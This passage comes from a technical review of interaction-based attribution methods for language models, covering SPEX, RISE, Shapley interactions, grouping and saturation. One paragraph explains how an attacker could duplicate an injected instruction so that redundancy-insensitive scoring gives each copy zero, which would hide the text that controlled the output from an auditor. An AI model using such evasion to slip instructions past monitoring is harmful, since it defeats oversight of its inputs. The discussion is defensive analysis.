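The advantage reverses when every token is necessary, since three necessary words take one AND term but seven OR terms. The meaning of the sign of a pair's term also depends on the form. When both words are needed, the AND form has a single term of +1 for the pair, while the OR form has +1 for each word and −1 for the pair.

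Li and Zhang therefore split the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. For "either suffices", this sum is 1 in the OR form and 3 in the AND form, so the method selects the OR form. It can also ignore small errors in the outputs, for example up to 5% of the difference between the full and masked texts, if this shortens the list of terms.

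There are about twice as many possible terms as outputs, so many different splits reproduce the outputs exactly, and choosing the split with the smallest total doesn't always leave just one. In the earlier model, A alone gives 2, B alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. In AND form, A has 2 and the pair has −1. In OR form, A has 1, B has −1 and the pair has 1. Ignoring signs, both totals are 3. A reader could infer from the OR form that A and B can each produce the same effect, even though B alone gives 0. An OR term can therefore be part of a compact description of the outputs even when an equally compact description omits it.

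### Limits

All these methods assume that there are few interactions. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail otherwise, and redundancy itself can break the assumption. In Fourier form, $m$ interchangeable copies have a coefficient of $-1/2^m$ for every nonempty group. Ten copies therefore have 1,023 coefficients of about −0.001 each. A list of the 200 largest can't include them all, and the SPEX decoder has no dominant coefficient to find.

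Random masking adds to the problem. At the smallest budget that Butler and colleagues tested, ProxySPEX would use 9,216 masks for a 512-word text, and only about nine of them would hide all ten copies. The surrogate could predict almost all the other outputs correctly without learning that the clue matters. To detect this kind of redundancy, a researcher would probably need to suspect it first and mask all the copies on purpose.

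ProxySPEX also needs hierarchy. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five features each and no smaller interactions among the same features. Trees have the same difficulty with a function that returns 1 when an odd number of inputs are on, because no single split improves the prediction, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first one.

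Thies and colleagues criticize the extraction step because the number of Fourier coefficients in a tree can grow as fast as $4^d$ with its depth $d$, reaching about 1,000 at depth five and a million at depth ten. ProxySPEX therefore has to discard many of them. Their alternative, ProxySHAP, computes Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees' leaves. Across 54 datasets, they report that it has lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of model runs.

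They also point out that ProxySPEX gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors, but the correction becomes noisy for large groups of features. For interactions of up to $k$ features, they recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features or when the number of model runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For three-way interactions in a 500-word text, with each word as a feature, that means far more than 250,000 runs.

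Even without this correction, interactions take much more computation than single-token scores. For a 512-word text, they require 9,216 model runs, compared with 513 for leave-one-out scores. This is practical for a small classifier, but less so for a large model that has to process a long prompt on each run.

The results can also be hard to read. Both SPEX papers acknowledge this and call for better ways to display interactions. A Fourier coefficient describes the difference between keeping an odd and an even number of words, which few readers would find intuitive. Converting it to AND terms helps, but a single coefficient for five words can produce terms for all 31 nonempty groups of those words. AND-OR explanations can be long too. The prompt sensitivity study matched the outputs closely with the top 3% to 5% of interactions. But a question with 13 scored words has 16,384 possible terms,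 so 3% is still about 490 terms.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose a five-tier standard for judging explanations. They include SPEX, which Yu co-developed, among the language-model methods that have difficulty meeting parts of it. They favor results in a form that experts in the relevant field already use, such as logical rules, and call for tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks. The input-feature experiments used three datasets for SPEX and four for ProxySPEX.

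## The case for crediting unique information or whole groups

A list of interactions can run to hundreds of terms, but many users want one number for each part of a prompt. A method can provide this without dividing a joint effect among dependent inputs, either by crediting each input only for information the others don't contain or by scoring the dependent inputs together as one group.

### Credit for what the rest of the prompt lacks

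Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, credit only unique information. Their method, RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), scores units such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or a turn in a conversation. The score is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much a unit tells us about the output when we already know all the other units. With $C_i$ for the unit, $C_{-i}$ for the others and $Y$ for the output,

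$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; Y \mid C_{-i}) = E\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Y \mid C_i, C_{-i})\,\|\,p(Y \mid C_{-i})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are the same. RISE then turns the results into shares of a total:

$$\text{RISE}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon},$$

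where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

RISE resembles a conditional leave-one-out score, because conditional scoring would also use $p(Y \mid C_{-i})$ for the output without the unit. Unlike that score, RISE can't be negative, and it averages over many prompts.

That average is a problem when explaining a single output. Nothing varies in one fixed prompt, so the mutual information between a passage and the output is zero however much the model relies on the passage. Sengupta and colleagues name nearest-neighbour, kernel and variational estimators, which use numerical representations of the units collected over many prompts or generation steps. They say that storing representations and outputs avoids rerunning the language model for each unit, but they give no method for scoring one fixed prompt.

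The obvious way to score a single prompt is to drop the average and compare the model's output distributions with and without the unit. This still requires computing the output without the unit, either by filling the gap with likely text or by deleting the unit. With deletion, RISE is nearly the same as an ordinary leave-one-out score.

### Two identical pieces of advice

Sengupta and colleagues introduce RISE with an example about directions to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left. Person B repeats this, and Person C says to take the second right. The listener turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation that credits mainly A and gives almost nothing to B, who only repeats A, or to C, whose advice doesn't help explain the left turn.

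RISE doesn't produce this explanation, because its formula can't distinguish the original from the copy. The paper's own Corollary 1 states that two exact duplicates both score zero, since A and B each add nothing once the other is known.

When A and B both score zero, C can get all the credit. Suppose a model turns left with probability 0.95 given all three pieces of advice, and removing either A or B changes nothing, but removing C raises the probability to 0.99. The divergences are 0 for A, 0 for B and about 0.04 for C, so C's share is 100%. C gets this credit even though its advice made the left turn less likely, because a divergence is positive whichever way the output moves.

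The paper contains a formula that would give the desired answer. It splits the information in a group by adding the members in order:

$$I(Y; A, B \mid C) = I(Y; A \mid C) + I(Y; B \mid A, C).$$

If inputs A and B carry the same information, whichever we add first gets all the credit and the other gets none. Crediting the first is therefore a convention. It may suit a conversation, where the order reflects who spoke first, but it makes less sense for two web pages that a search engine returned in arbitrary order. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each input half the credit.

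Corollary 1 also conflicts with the paper's Proposition 1, under which adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. Under the corollary, if the added unit is an exact copy of an instruction that had a positive score, the instruction's score falls to zero.

Sengupta and colleagues argue that an instruction should have the same importance however often a prompt repeats it. They say that other methods may give an instruction repeated five times about five times as much importance. Shapley values avoid this because interchangeable copies split the credit a single copy would get. Under RISE, two or more copies get a total importance of zero.

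### Tests with repeated text

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with questions from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers appear in a given passage. They repeated instructions, paraphrased text, reordered it and added overlapping passages. They compared scores only when the model's answer stayed the same, and counted any change in them as instability in the explanation.

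This rule is too strict. If a model needs an instruction to produce its answer, adding a second copy to the prompt can leave the answer unchanged but make the original copy unnecessary. A correct score for the answer's dependence on the original copy should then change.

The table gives results for 20 examples. Rank stability is the correlation between the rankings before and after the change. Dup-Split measures how much a method spreads credit across duplicates, so lower is better. The perturbation method removes units and measures the change in the output.

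| Method | Rank stability | Overlap of top five units | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the alternatives, but on Dup-Split it did better than perturbation and worse than attention. It also had the least stable rankings, which they defend as a deliberate result of moving credit away from copies. In their appendix, they report very different figures for RISE, with a Dup-Split of 0.06 to 0.10 and a rank stability of 0.69 to 0.74, and don't explain the difference.

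Another test used 30 examples with overlapping passages. Removing the two units that RISE ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the answer by 3.79 more than removing the two it ranked lowest. Leave-one-out scores gave the same difference and the same spread, 5.48. The two methods' results for splitting credit across overlapping passages also matched to four decimal places. The test therefore shows no advantage for RISE over the older method, and the matching results are what we would expect if RISE was in practice a leave-one-out score.

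In another example, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the question, while a lightweight version of RISE gave the question almost none and the system instruction 27%. Sengupta and colleagues present RISE's result as a success, because removing the question disrupts the output regardless of the evidence. But a passage can usually answer many questions, so the user's question can seldom be inferred from the rest of the prompt. By the definition of RISE, the question should therefore score highly.

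### What a zero is good for

If a search returns the same passage twice, a score of zero for both copies can be useful to someone who wants to shorten the prompt, because they can probably delete either copy. Deleting both would remove the information, so they need to recalculate the scores after each deletion.

Sengupta and colleagues' method for shortening prompts omits this step. It always keeps the most recent units, then scores each older unit by what it adds to the recent ones and keeps the highest-scoring few. Because the method doesn't compare older units with each other, two copies of an important older passage would get the same high score, and it could keep both.

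Whether a score of zero justifies dropping one copy depends on how the researcher computes it. If two copies of an instruction always appear together, the mutual information is zero for every model, even one that follows the instruction only when it appears twice. This is the same as the "both needed" case of "Burkina Faso". Deleting one copy and rerunning the model would distinguish a model that needs both copies from one that needs only one.

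RISE's zero scores for repeated content mislead someone who wants to know whether the model used that content. Sengupta and colleagues suggest using RISE to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. They worry that other methods give repeated malicious instructions too much credit and make them look legitimate. But an attacker could reduce each copy's RISE score to zero by including the same instruction twice, and an auditor looking for high scores would then miss the text that controlled the output.

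Evidence from systems that answer questions with retrieved documents supports this concern. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measures how well different scores detect whether such a system took a claim from the retrieved text or from its training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which fits an additive surrogate to the model's outputs under random removals, reached 0.51 on one model. According to the paper, removing a passage has little effect if the model can get the same answer from another passage or from memory, whichever source it used.

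*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that could produce a wrong label because of this problem. The rule takes the leave-one-out scores of $k$ passages, sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. A passage counts as a source if its share is at least $1/k$. Otherwise, the rule attributes that share to the model's stored knowledge. If no removal lowers the probability of the answer, the rule attributes everything to stored knowledge. It could therefore attribute an answer to stored knowledge when the answer came from a passage that appears twice.

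### Scoring dependent tokens as one unit

Masking both copies together avoids these zeros. Sengupta and colleagues define a group version of their score, $I(Y; C_g \mid C_{-g})$, which measures what a group $g$ adds to the rest of the prompt. In the café example, A and B would get a high score as a group.

Captum offers the same option for other attribution methods. Its feature masks let a user remove several features together and give them one score. Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping the city with the state in their example, and the name "Dave" with the pronoun "His". Their sample code replaces the name and pronoun with "Sarah" and "Her", so grouping them prevents prompts that pair "Sarah" with "His". The words within a single name may also need grouping, because replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" would probably produce a city that doesn't exist in Florida.

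For "Burkina Faso", the group score is 1 in all four models. The score uses only the outputs with the whole name present and with the whole name removed, so it doesn't depend on what the model does with half the name, but it also doesn't distinguish the four models.

Merging tokens into a group can hide their large individual effects. In the invented logits for "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" lowers the logit by 6 and masking "fails" lowers it by 5. Masking both lowers it by only 1, because "impress" is positive without them. A reader who saw only the group's leave-one-out score of 1 would think "never fails" hardly mattered.

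Merging words also changes the scores of words outside the group. Scored separately, "never" has a Shapley value of 1.5, "fails" 0.5 and "impress" 1. If "never fails" is one unit, it gets 1 instead of its members' total of 2, and "impress" gets 2. The scores change because the Shapley value divides joint effects equally among units, and merging reduces the number of units from three to two. Two analysts who group the same text differently can therefore get different scores for a word that neither of them grouped.

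In the Captum prompt, a single score for the location would not show whether the city or the state had the larger effect. For "golfing" it was the city, but for "cooking" it was the state (−0.35, compared with −0.27 for the city).

Users of Captum choose the groups themselves, and Miglani and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work. A researcher could group words that occur together far more often than by chance, or passages with nearly identical wording. Such rules find dependence in the data but can miss a paraphrase that the model treats as a substitute. Suppose a prompt states a fact three times and a researcher groups only two of the copies. Masking the group then changes nothing, because the third copy remains. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the group and the third copy, although each copy would get one third if scored separately.

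*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this kind of repetition in long documents with text and charts. It compared 59 facts that appeared more than once with 98 that appeared only once. Masking one copy of a repeated fact could leave the answer unchanged if another copy remained. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, but together they received about as much as the only source of an unrepeated fact. A group's total was therefore fairly stable, even though the individual scores weren't. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how common repetition is.

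Repetition also affects which questions end up in benchmarks. The paper examined a method that masks one part of a page at a time to find the source of each answer, then discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. A benchmark built this way would contain fewer repeated facts than the original documents, which could make attribution methods look more reliable than they are.

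Grouping can't remove a copy of a fact that the model has memorised, so masking every mention of the fact in the input may not change the answer, even if the model relied on the text in that instance. In *Cited but Unused*, removing all the retrieved text separated the two sources of a claim better than removing one passage did, but still reached only 0.62 to 0.75.

A researcher can recover some of the lost detail by reporting each member's leave-one-out score along with the group score, which takes one extra run per member. For two tokens, these scores distinguish all four models of "Burkina Faso". For larger groups, more than one model can fit the scores, and only the interactions among the members can tell those models apart.

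### When equally good models disagree

Grouping also has a statistical justification. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They define these as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for that feature is higher.
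- It is stable if it is the same for every model trained in the same way.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The scores are overall importances, such as the average size of a feature's Shapley value across a dataset. The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one trained model and the second scores higher in another. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the idea that many models can fit the same data about equally well.

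To prove this, suppose a ranking is complete, so that it places, say, A above B. If it is also stable, it places A above B for every model. But some model gives B the higher score, and a ranking faithful to that model must place B above A, so a complete and stable ranking cannot be faithful to every model.

Most of the argument therefore rests on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a model swaps their scores without changing the model's accuracy. For "Burkina Faso", swapping the words turns the "only A used" model into an equally accurate model that uses only B. But in the "either suffices" and "both needed" models, the two words have equal scores, so swapping them leaves the scores unchanged. If training always produced one of those models, no two models would disagree about which word scores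 higher. Caraker and colleagues argue that exact ties almost never occur when training involves randomness, but acknowledge that this part of their argument is informal.

Their experiments also show that correlation alone doesn't make rankings unstable. They trained 50 models with different random seeds on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a survey of 77 datasets, 92% had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5, and 68% had a correlated pair whose order was unstable.

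The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains several models with different seeds, typically 25, and averages each feature's importance across them. If each feature in a group dominates equally often, the averages are equal and the features tie. Real averages are rarely exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues test the difference between two features:

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference}|}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{M}},$$

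where $M$ is the number of models. They treat a pair as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96. They also recommend reporting a total for each correlated group and describing its members as interchangeable, which gives grouping a role even when separate scores are available.

Averaging can require many models. For the two tumour measurements, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of changes in order only from 45% to 30%. The rate was zero with 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so the order could not change if each average included all of them. Their formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

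### One fixed language model

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes a set of possible models, not a single deployed one. For one fixed language model, with a fixed mask and value function, a ranking can be both faithful and complete. If the model uses "Burkina" and ignores "Faso", the correct ranking places "Burkina" first.

Averaging scores across models would give the wrong answer here, because averaging a model that uses only "Burkina" with one that uses only "Faso" gives each word a score of one half, which describes neither model. The average is useful for learning which words models of this kind tend to rely on, but not for explaining why this model gave this answer. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own scores, with a warning that the scores might change after retraining.

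Retraining a large language model 25 times to explain it would be far too expensive. Caraker and colleagues tried a small version of the experiment by fine-tuning DistilBERT on film reviews with five different seeds. They ranked words by how much attention they received, and 14.5% of neighbouring pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. "Not" and "bad" changed order in 40% of comparisons. If each comparison is between two models, one model that differed from the other four would be enough to produce that result, because it would disagree in four of the ten possible pairings. All five models started from the same pretrained network, so the test probably understates how much independently trained models would differ. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that it doesn't extend their theorem to language models.

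The logic of the proof does apply to choices that a researcher can vary without retraining, because it doesn't require the conflicting scores to come from different models. Suppose "Burkina" scores higher than "Faso" when the mask is a blank, and lower when it is an unrelated word. Then no ranking can match both sets of scores, stay the same for both masks and avoid a tie. The researcher doesn't have to assume this conflict, since a few more runs of the same model will show whether it exists. Reporting a tie is reasonable if the order depends on the mask, but it would discard information about the model if the order stays the same for every plausible mask.

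## When a negative interaction shows a dependence the model has learned

A negative interaction between "Burkina" and "Faso" shows that the model has learned that the two words go together only if the model treats them as substitutes and does so because they occurred together in its training data. The score can be negative even when the model doesn't treat the words as substitutes, and a model could treat words as substitutes for a different reason.

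### Planted evidence

Ordinary text is a poor test of the claim about substitutes, because nobody knows in advance which tokens a trained model treats as substitutes. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) addressed the same problem for single-token scores. They planted shortcuts in the training data so that the classifier learned to rely on words they had chosen, then checked whether attribution methods highlighted those words. They compared many configurations of four popular methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found the shortcuts better than the supposedly superior ones.

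Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, extended the idea to pairs. He used Laya, an open model that reads a short text and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. The texts were user requests in Portuguese, and the answers were intents, such as setting a calendar entry. Brom inserted five invented tokens into the training data and forced the labels to follow three rules:

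- One token determined an intent by itself (unique evidence).
- Either of two tokens determined a second intent (redundant evidence).
- Two other tokens determined a third intent, but only together (synergic evidence).

He trained the model with three random seeds, and it learned all three rules each time. The lower bounds on its accuracy ranged from 0.968 to 0.994. To compute the interactions, he split each request into at most eight words or spans and ran the model on every combination of kept and deleted parts, up to 256 per request. The value function was the log-odds of the chosen intent.

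Brom then checked whether the Möbius terms had the pattern that each rule would suggest. For the redundant tokens A and B, he required

$$m(\{A,B\}) \le -\tfrac{1}{2}\min\bigl(m(\{A\}),\, m(\{B\})\bigr).$$

In the pattern expected for redundant items, the output when both tokens appear together falls short of the sum of their separate effects by at least half of the smaller effect. All the redundant test items had this pattern, but only 35% to 38% of the unique items and 3% to 6% of the synergic items had the patterns expected for them.

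The model had learned those rules too, but not in the form Brom expected. The unique token pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer stored it as exactly 1, which made it impossible to separate the token's own effect from its interactions. Each synergic token was supposed to have no effect alone, but typically moved the log-odds by 2.4 (a factor of 11 in the odds). The joint term was much larger, at about 17 in log-odds. A model can therefore follow a rule almost perfectly and still have interactions that don't match it. Brom kept only the redundant tokens as ground truth.

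He then compared how well several methods classified the evidence as unique, redundant, synergic or none of these. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages the results across labels.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which detects interactions hierarchically | 0.889 |
| Sign of leave-one-out score minus effect alone | 0.773 |
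| Möbius terms from exact probabilities | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of single and pair effects | 0.300 |

Brom rounded the probabilities to two decimals to imitate Jev, a commercial model that returns only rounded values. The Möbius terms did worse than the Shapley index even though the Möbius terms came from unrounded probabilities. A pair's Möbius term uses only texts in which everything else is missing, while the Shapley index also averages over fuller texts. Brom found a similar weakness on ordinary requests, where adding up the Möbius terms for single words and pairs typically predicted the log-odds worse than a constant would. A function of single words and pairs, fitted to all the masked versions of a request, typically explained 86% to 93% of the variation in the log-odds.

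The third method in the table is cheap enough to use on long texts. For a feature $i$, it computes

$$\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr],$$

which is the effect of adding the feature last minus the effect of adding it first. With two features, this is exactly their interaction. With more, it is the sum of all the Möbius terms that involve $i$ and at least one other feature. A text of 500 tokens takes 1,002 runs. A negative result suggests that a token has a substitute somewhere in the text, but not which token it is.

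The Bayesian model estimates each effect along with its uncertainty. A probability rounded to 1.00 could correspond to any log-odds above about 5.3. Brom suspects that this imprecision left the pair effects too uncertain for the model to detect any redundancy, but he did not test this explanation.

One of Brom's examples shows why a method for finding redundancy is useful. For a request that means "notify me about the events in my calendar", Laya chose "set a calendar entry" with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word left the decision unchanged. For a question about the time difference between California and New York, its choice had a probability of 0.997, and removing the word "horária" (the "time" in "time difference") lowered that probability by 0.995. The probabilities are nearly the same, but changing one word could overturn only the second decision.

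The planted test is good evidence that interaction scores can detect substitutes, at least for short requests and one model. It doesn't show that they can detect a learned co-occurrence, because Brom planted a rule under which either token determines the intent, and a model can learn that rule from examples that never contain both tokens.

### Brackets and grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction scores on artificial languages in which certain symbols depend on each other. In the simplest, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. The remaining symbols are random. In another, round and square brackets have to be properly nested. They trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to tell valid strings from slightly corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so they must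 have learned the rules.

Jumelet and Zuidema then ranked each symbol's interactions with the others. A score of 1 means the symbol that a given symbol depends on always ranked highest, and random rankings score about 0.5. They also tested whether each word interacted most strongly with its grammatical parent, such as a subject noun with its verb, in a version of RoBERTa that judges whether English sentences are acceptable. The table gives results for the Shapley interaction index.

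| Replacement for removed features | Brackets | English sentences |
|---|---|---|
| vector of zeros | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| padding token | – | 0.67 |
| random symbols or words, drawn separately | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| random symbols or words, drawn together | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| likely symbols, given those kept | 0.99 | – |
| the other type of bracket | 1.00 | – |

The vector of zeros was the worst mask for brackets but the best for English sentences, so someone who chose a mask using the artificial task would have chosen badly for the real one. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem and consider it unsolved. The English results are also harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on grammatical parents. How well interactions matched the grammar correlated at only 0.14 with the model's prediction of whether a sentence was acceptable.

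These tests measure whether a dependent pair has a high score, not whether it has a negative one, and in the simplest language the score should in fact be positive. The language has three symbols. If we replace removed symbols at random, a valid string stays valid with probability 1 when we keep both of the first two symbols. If we keep one or neither, the first two symbols match with probability 1/3. The interaction is

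$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

In every valid string, each of these symbols determines the other, and the network has learned this perfectly. The interaction is still positive because the network's task is to check that the symbols match, which requires seeing both. The same would apply to a model that checks whether a verb agrees with its subject. A learned dependence can therefore produce a positive interaction, so a model with no negative interactions may still have learned the dependence.

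### Idioms and parts of words

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked at ordinary English from Wikipedia. They measured how pairs of tokens interact when GPT-2 or BERT predicts another token in the same text. They replaced removed tokens with padding and compared whole probability distributions, not single outputs:

$$\frac{\lVert v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\}) \rVert}{\lVert v(N) \rVert}.$$

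The value $v$ is a vector of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the double bars denote the vector's norm. A norm can't be negative, so this score measures how strongly two tokens interact but not whether they are redundant or synergistic.

Interactions became weaker as the two tokens moved further apart, and as they moved further from the token the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared pairs at equal distances. At a given distance, tokens with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more strongly, and this pattern was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2. Tokens from the same idiom, such as "break a leg", also interacted more strongly than other pairs, at all distances in BERT but mainly at larger ones in GPT-2.

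The comparison between autoregressive and masked models may not be reliable. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a 2023 abstract of the same study, reported a stronger idiom effect in autoregressive models than in masked ones. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) published a revised version as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*.

We might expect synergy in idioms, since "break" and "leg" mean something different together. But the words of an idiom also predict each other, so a model could treat them as redundant. An unsigned score would be the same whether both words were necessary or either one sufficed, provided the effects were equally large. The idiom result therefore shows that the models don't simply add up the effects of the words, but it doesn't show whether the interaction is synergy or redundancy.

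Singhvi and colleagues also found that, in a multilingual masked model, tokens from the same word interacted less than other adjacent tokens in English, German and Turkish. They suggest that a missing part of a word adds little because the model can infer it from the rest.

Whether this explanation works depends on what else remains in the text. If a word has two parts and the model can recognise it from either one, the interaction should be large, as in the "either suffices" model. If any one of three parts is enough, the interaction between any two is zero while the third remains, as with the interchangeable copies in an earlier example. The same happens with a two-part word if the model can recognise it from the rest of the sentence. A score near zero in the full text can therefore result from greater redundancy.

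### How training could link two tokens

Masked models may learn to treat collocated tokens as substitutes because of how they are trained. If training masks each token independently with a probability of 15%, "Faso" is still visible 85% of the time when "Burkina" is masked. The model can then fill in "Burkina" by memorising the name, without using the rest of the sentence. Levine and colleagues masked strongly associated words together to prevent this shortcut.

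Their results concern training speed and performance on later tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about interaction scores. A more direct test would train two models on the same text, one with independent masking and the other with whole names masked together. If the words in a name become substitutes because the model learns to fill in half-masked names, their interaction should be less negative in the second model. The words occur together equally often in both cases, so a difference would have to come from what the training rewarded.

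Autoregressive models are trained to predict each token only from the tokens before it, so they learn to predict "Faso" after "Burkina" but not "Burkina" from a later "Faso". They may still learn to recognise the country from "Faso" alone, since that would help predict the words that follow. The two words could therefore be less interchangeable in these models, and one could substitute for the other better than the other way round. Fine-tuning adds uncertainty for both types of model, because a classifier may not use a connection that the original model had learned.

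### Saturation and the output scale

Two tokens with completely separate effects can also have a negative interaction in probability, like the two words of praise in an earlier example. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with neither token, 2 with either one, and 8 with both. Each token always adds 6, so the interaction is 8 − 2 − 2 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.881 and 0.9997, and their interaction is

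$$0.9997 - 0.881 - 0.881 + 0.018 = -0.744.$$

This is another case of saturation, because one token leaves the probability little room to rise. The result would be the same whether the tokens always occur together or never do.

Changing the rest of the text can reverse the sign of the interaction. In the table, each token adds 6 to the log-odds in every row, and only the starting log-odds differ.

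| Log-odds with neither | Probability with neither, one, both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005, 0.018, 0.881 | +0.845 |
| −6 | 0.002, 0.5, 0.998 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018, 0.881, 0.9997 | −0.744 |

The tokens look synergistic when the rest of the text is strong evidence against the answer, and redundant when it is weaker evidence against it. Log-probabilities, which researchers often use for generated text, follow a different pattern. With the values from the last row, the interaction is −3.76 for both the log-probability of the answer and the log-probability that the answer is wrong.

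The probability scale is still valid. In the last row, one token alone produces 88% of the total change in probability but only half of the change in log-odds. A user who only needs to know whether deleting one token would change the answer may reasonably call the tokens redundant, but this redundancy isn't evidence that the model has learned a connection between them.

A stricter test is whether the interaction stays negative on every scale that preserves the order of the outputs. Suppose two tokens each raise the output by the same amount alone. If the output is higher with both tokens than with one, we can stretch or compress the scale to make the interaction positive, negative or zero. If it is no higher with both than with one, the interaction is negative on every such scale. The "either suffices" case passes this test, but the log-odds example doesn't.

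Rounding can hide the difference. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each token adds 10. The log-odds are then 6 with one token and 16 with both, but an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals returns 1.00 in both cases. The rounded probabilities would pass the stricter test even though the two effects are separate. This could happen often with a model like Jev, whose probability for the full request was at least 0.995 in 71% to 79% of cases in Brom's data.

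### Saturation inside the model

Log-odds avoid the ceiling that comes from converting scores to probabilities, but a network's internal response can also level off. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found what looks like saturation in a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. Their method, Integrated Hessians, moves the input gradually from a baseline $x'$ to the actual text $x$ and measures how the effect of one feature changes with another:

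$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

The second derivative is zero if the two features simply add their effects. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, so this derivative is zero on the pieces and undefined at the bends. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the bends with smooth curves before computing it, which doesn't require retraining the network.

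In a review that described a film with several negative adjectives, "movie" interacted negatively with each adjective, but the adjectives interacted positively with each other. Janizek and colleagues explain that one negative adjective stands out, while each additional one matters less. Here a positive score indicates redundancy, because the output measures positive sentiment and the adjectives lower it. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two adjectives, −3 with either one and −4 with both. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 2. A researcher has to know which way the tokens move the output before interpreting the sign.

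The adjectives may well occur together in negative reviews, but a model that had learned only that each one indicates a negative review could show the same pattern.

Janizek and colleagues also give an example of a negative interaction caused by cancellation. A network returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 if both or neither are. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is negative on every scale and would also satisfy the inequality that Brom used for redundant tokens. But the two inputs aren't substitutes, since adding one to the other removes the whole effect. Checking that the output with both tokens is no lower than the output with one is enough to rule out cancellation of this kind.

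### Synonyms that seldom appear together

Even when a model treats two tokens as substitutes, they may rarely have occurred together in its training data. Suppose a classifier identifies texts about furniture, and either "sofa" or "couch" is enough for a score of 1. Most writers use only one of the two words in a text. In a million texts, 10,000 might contain "sofa" and 5,000 "couch". If the words occurred independently, about 50 texts would contain both. If only 10 do, Church and Hanks's measure of association is $\log_2(10/50)$, or about −2.3.

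The interaction between "sofa" and "couch" is still −1, the same as for "Burkina" and "Faso" in the "either suffices" model, even though "sofa" and "couch" occur together much less often than they would by chance and "Burkina" and "Faso" almost always occur together. The classifier probably learned about "sofa" and "couch" from separate texts with the same label, or from the similar words that surround them. We can't tell from the sign and size of the interaction whether a model learned in one of these ways or learned that one word accompanies the other.

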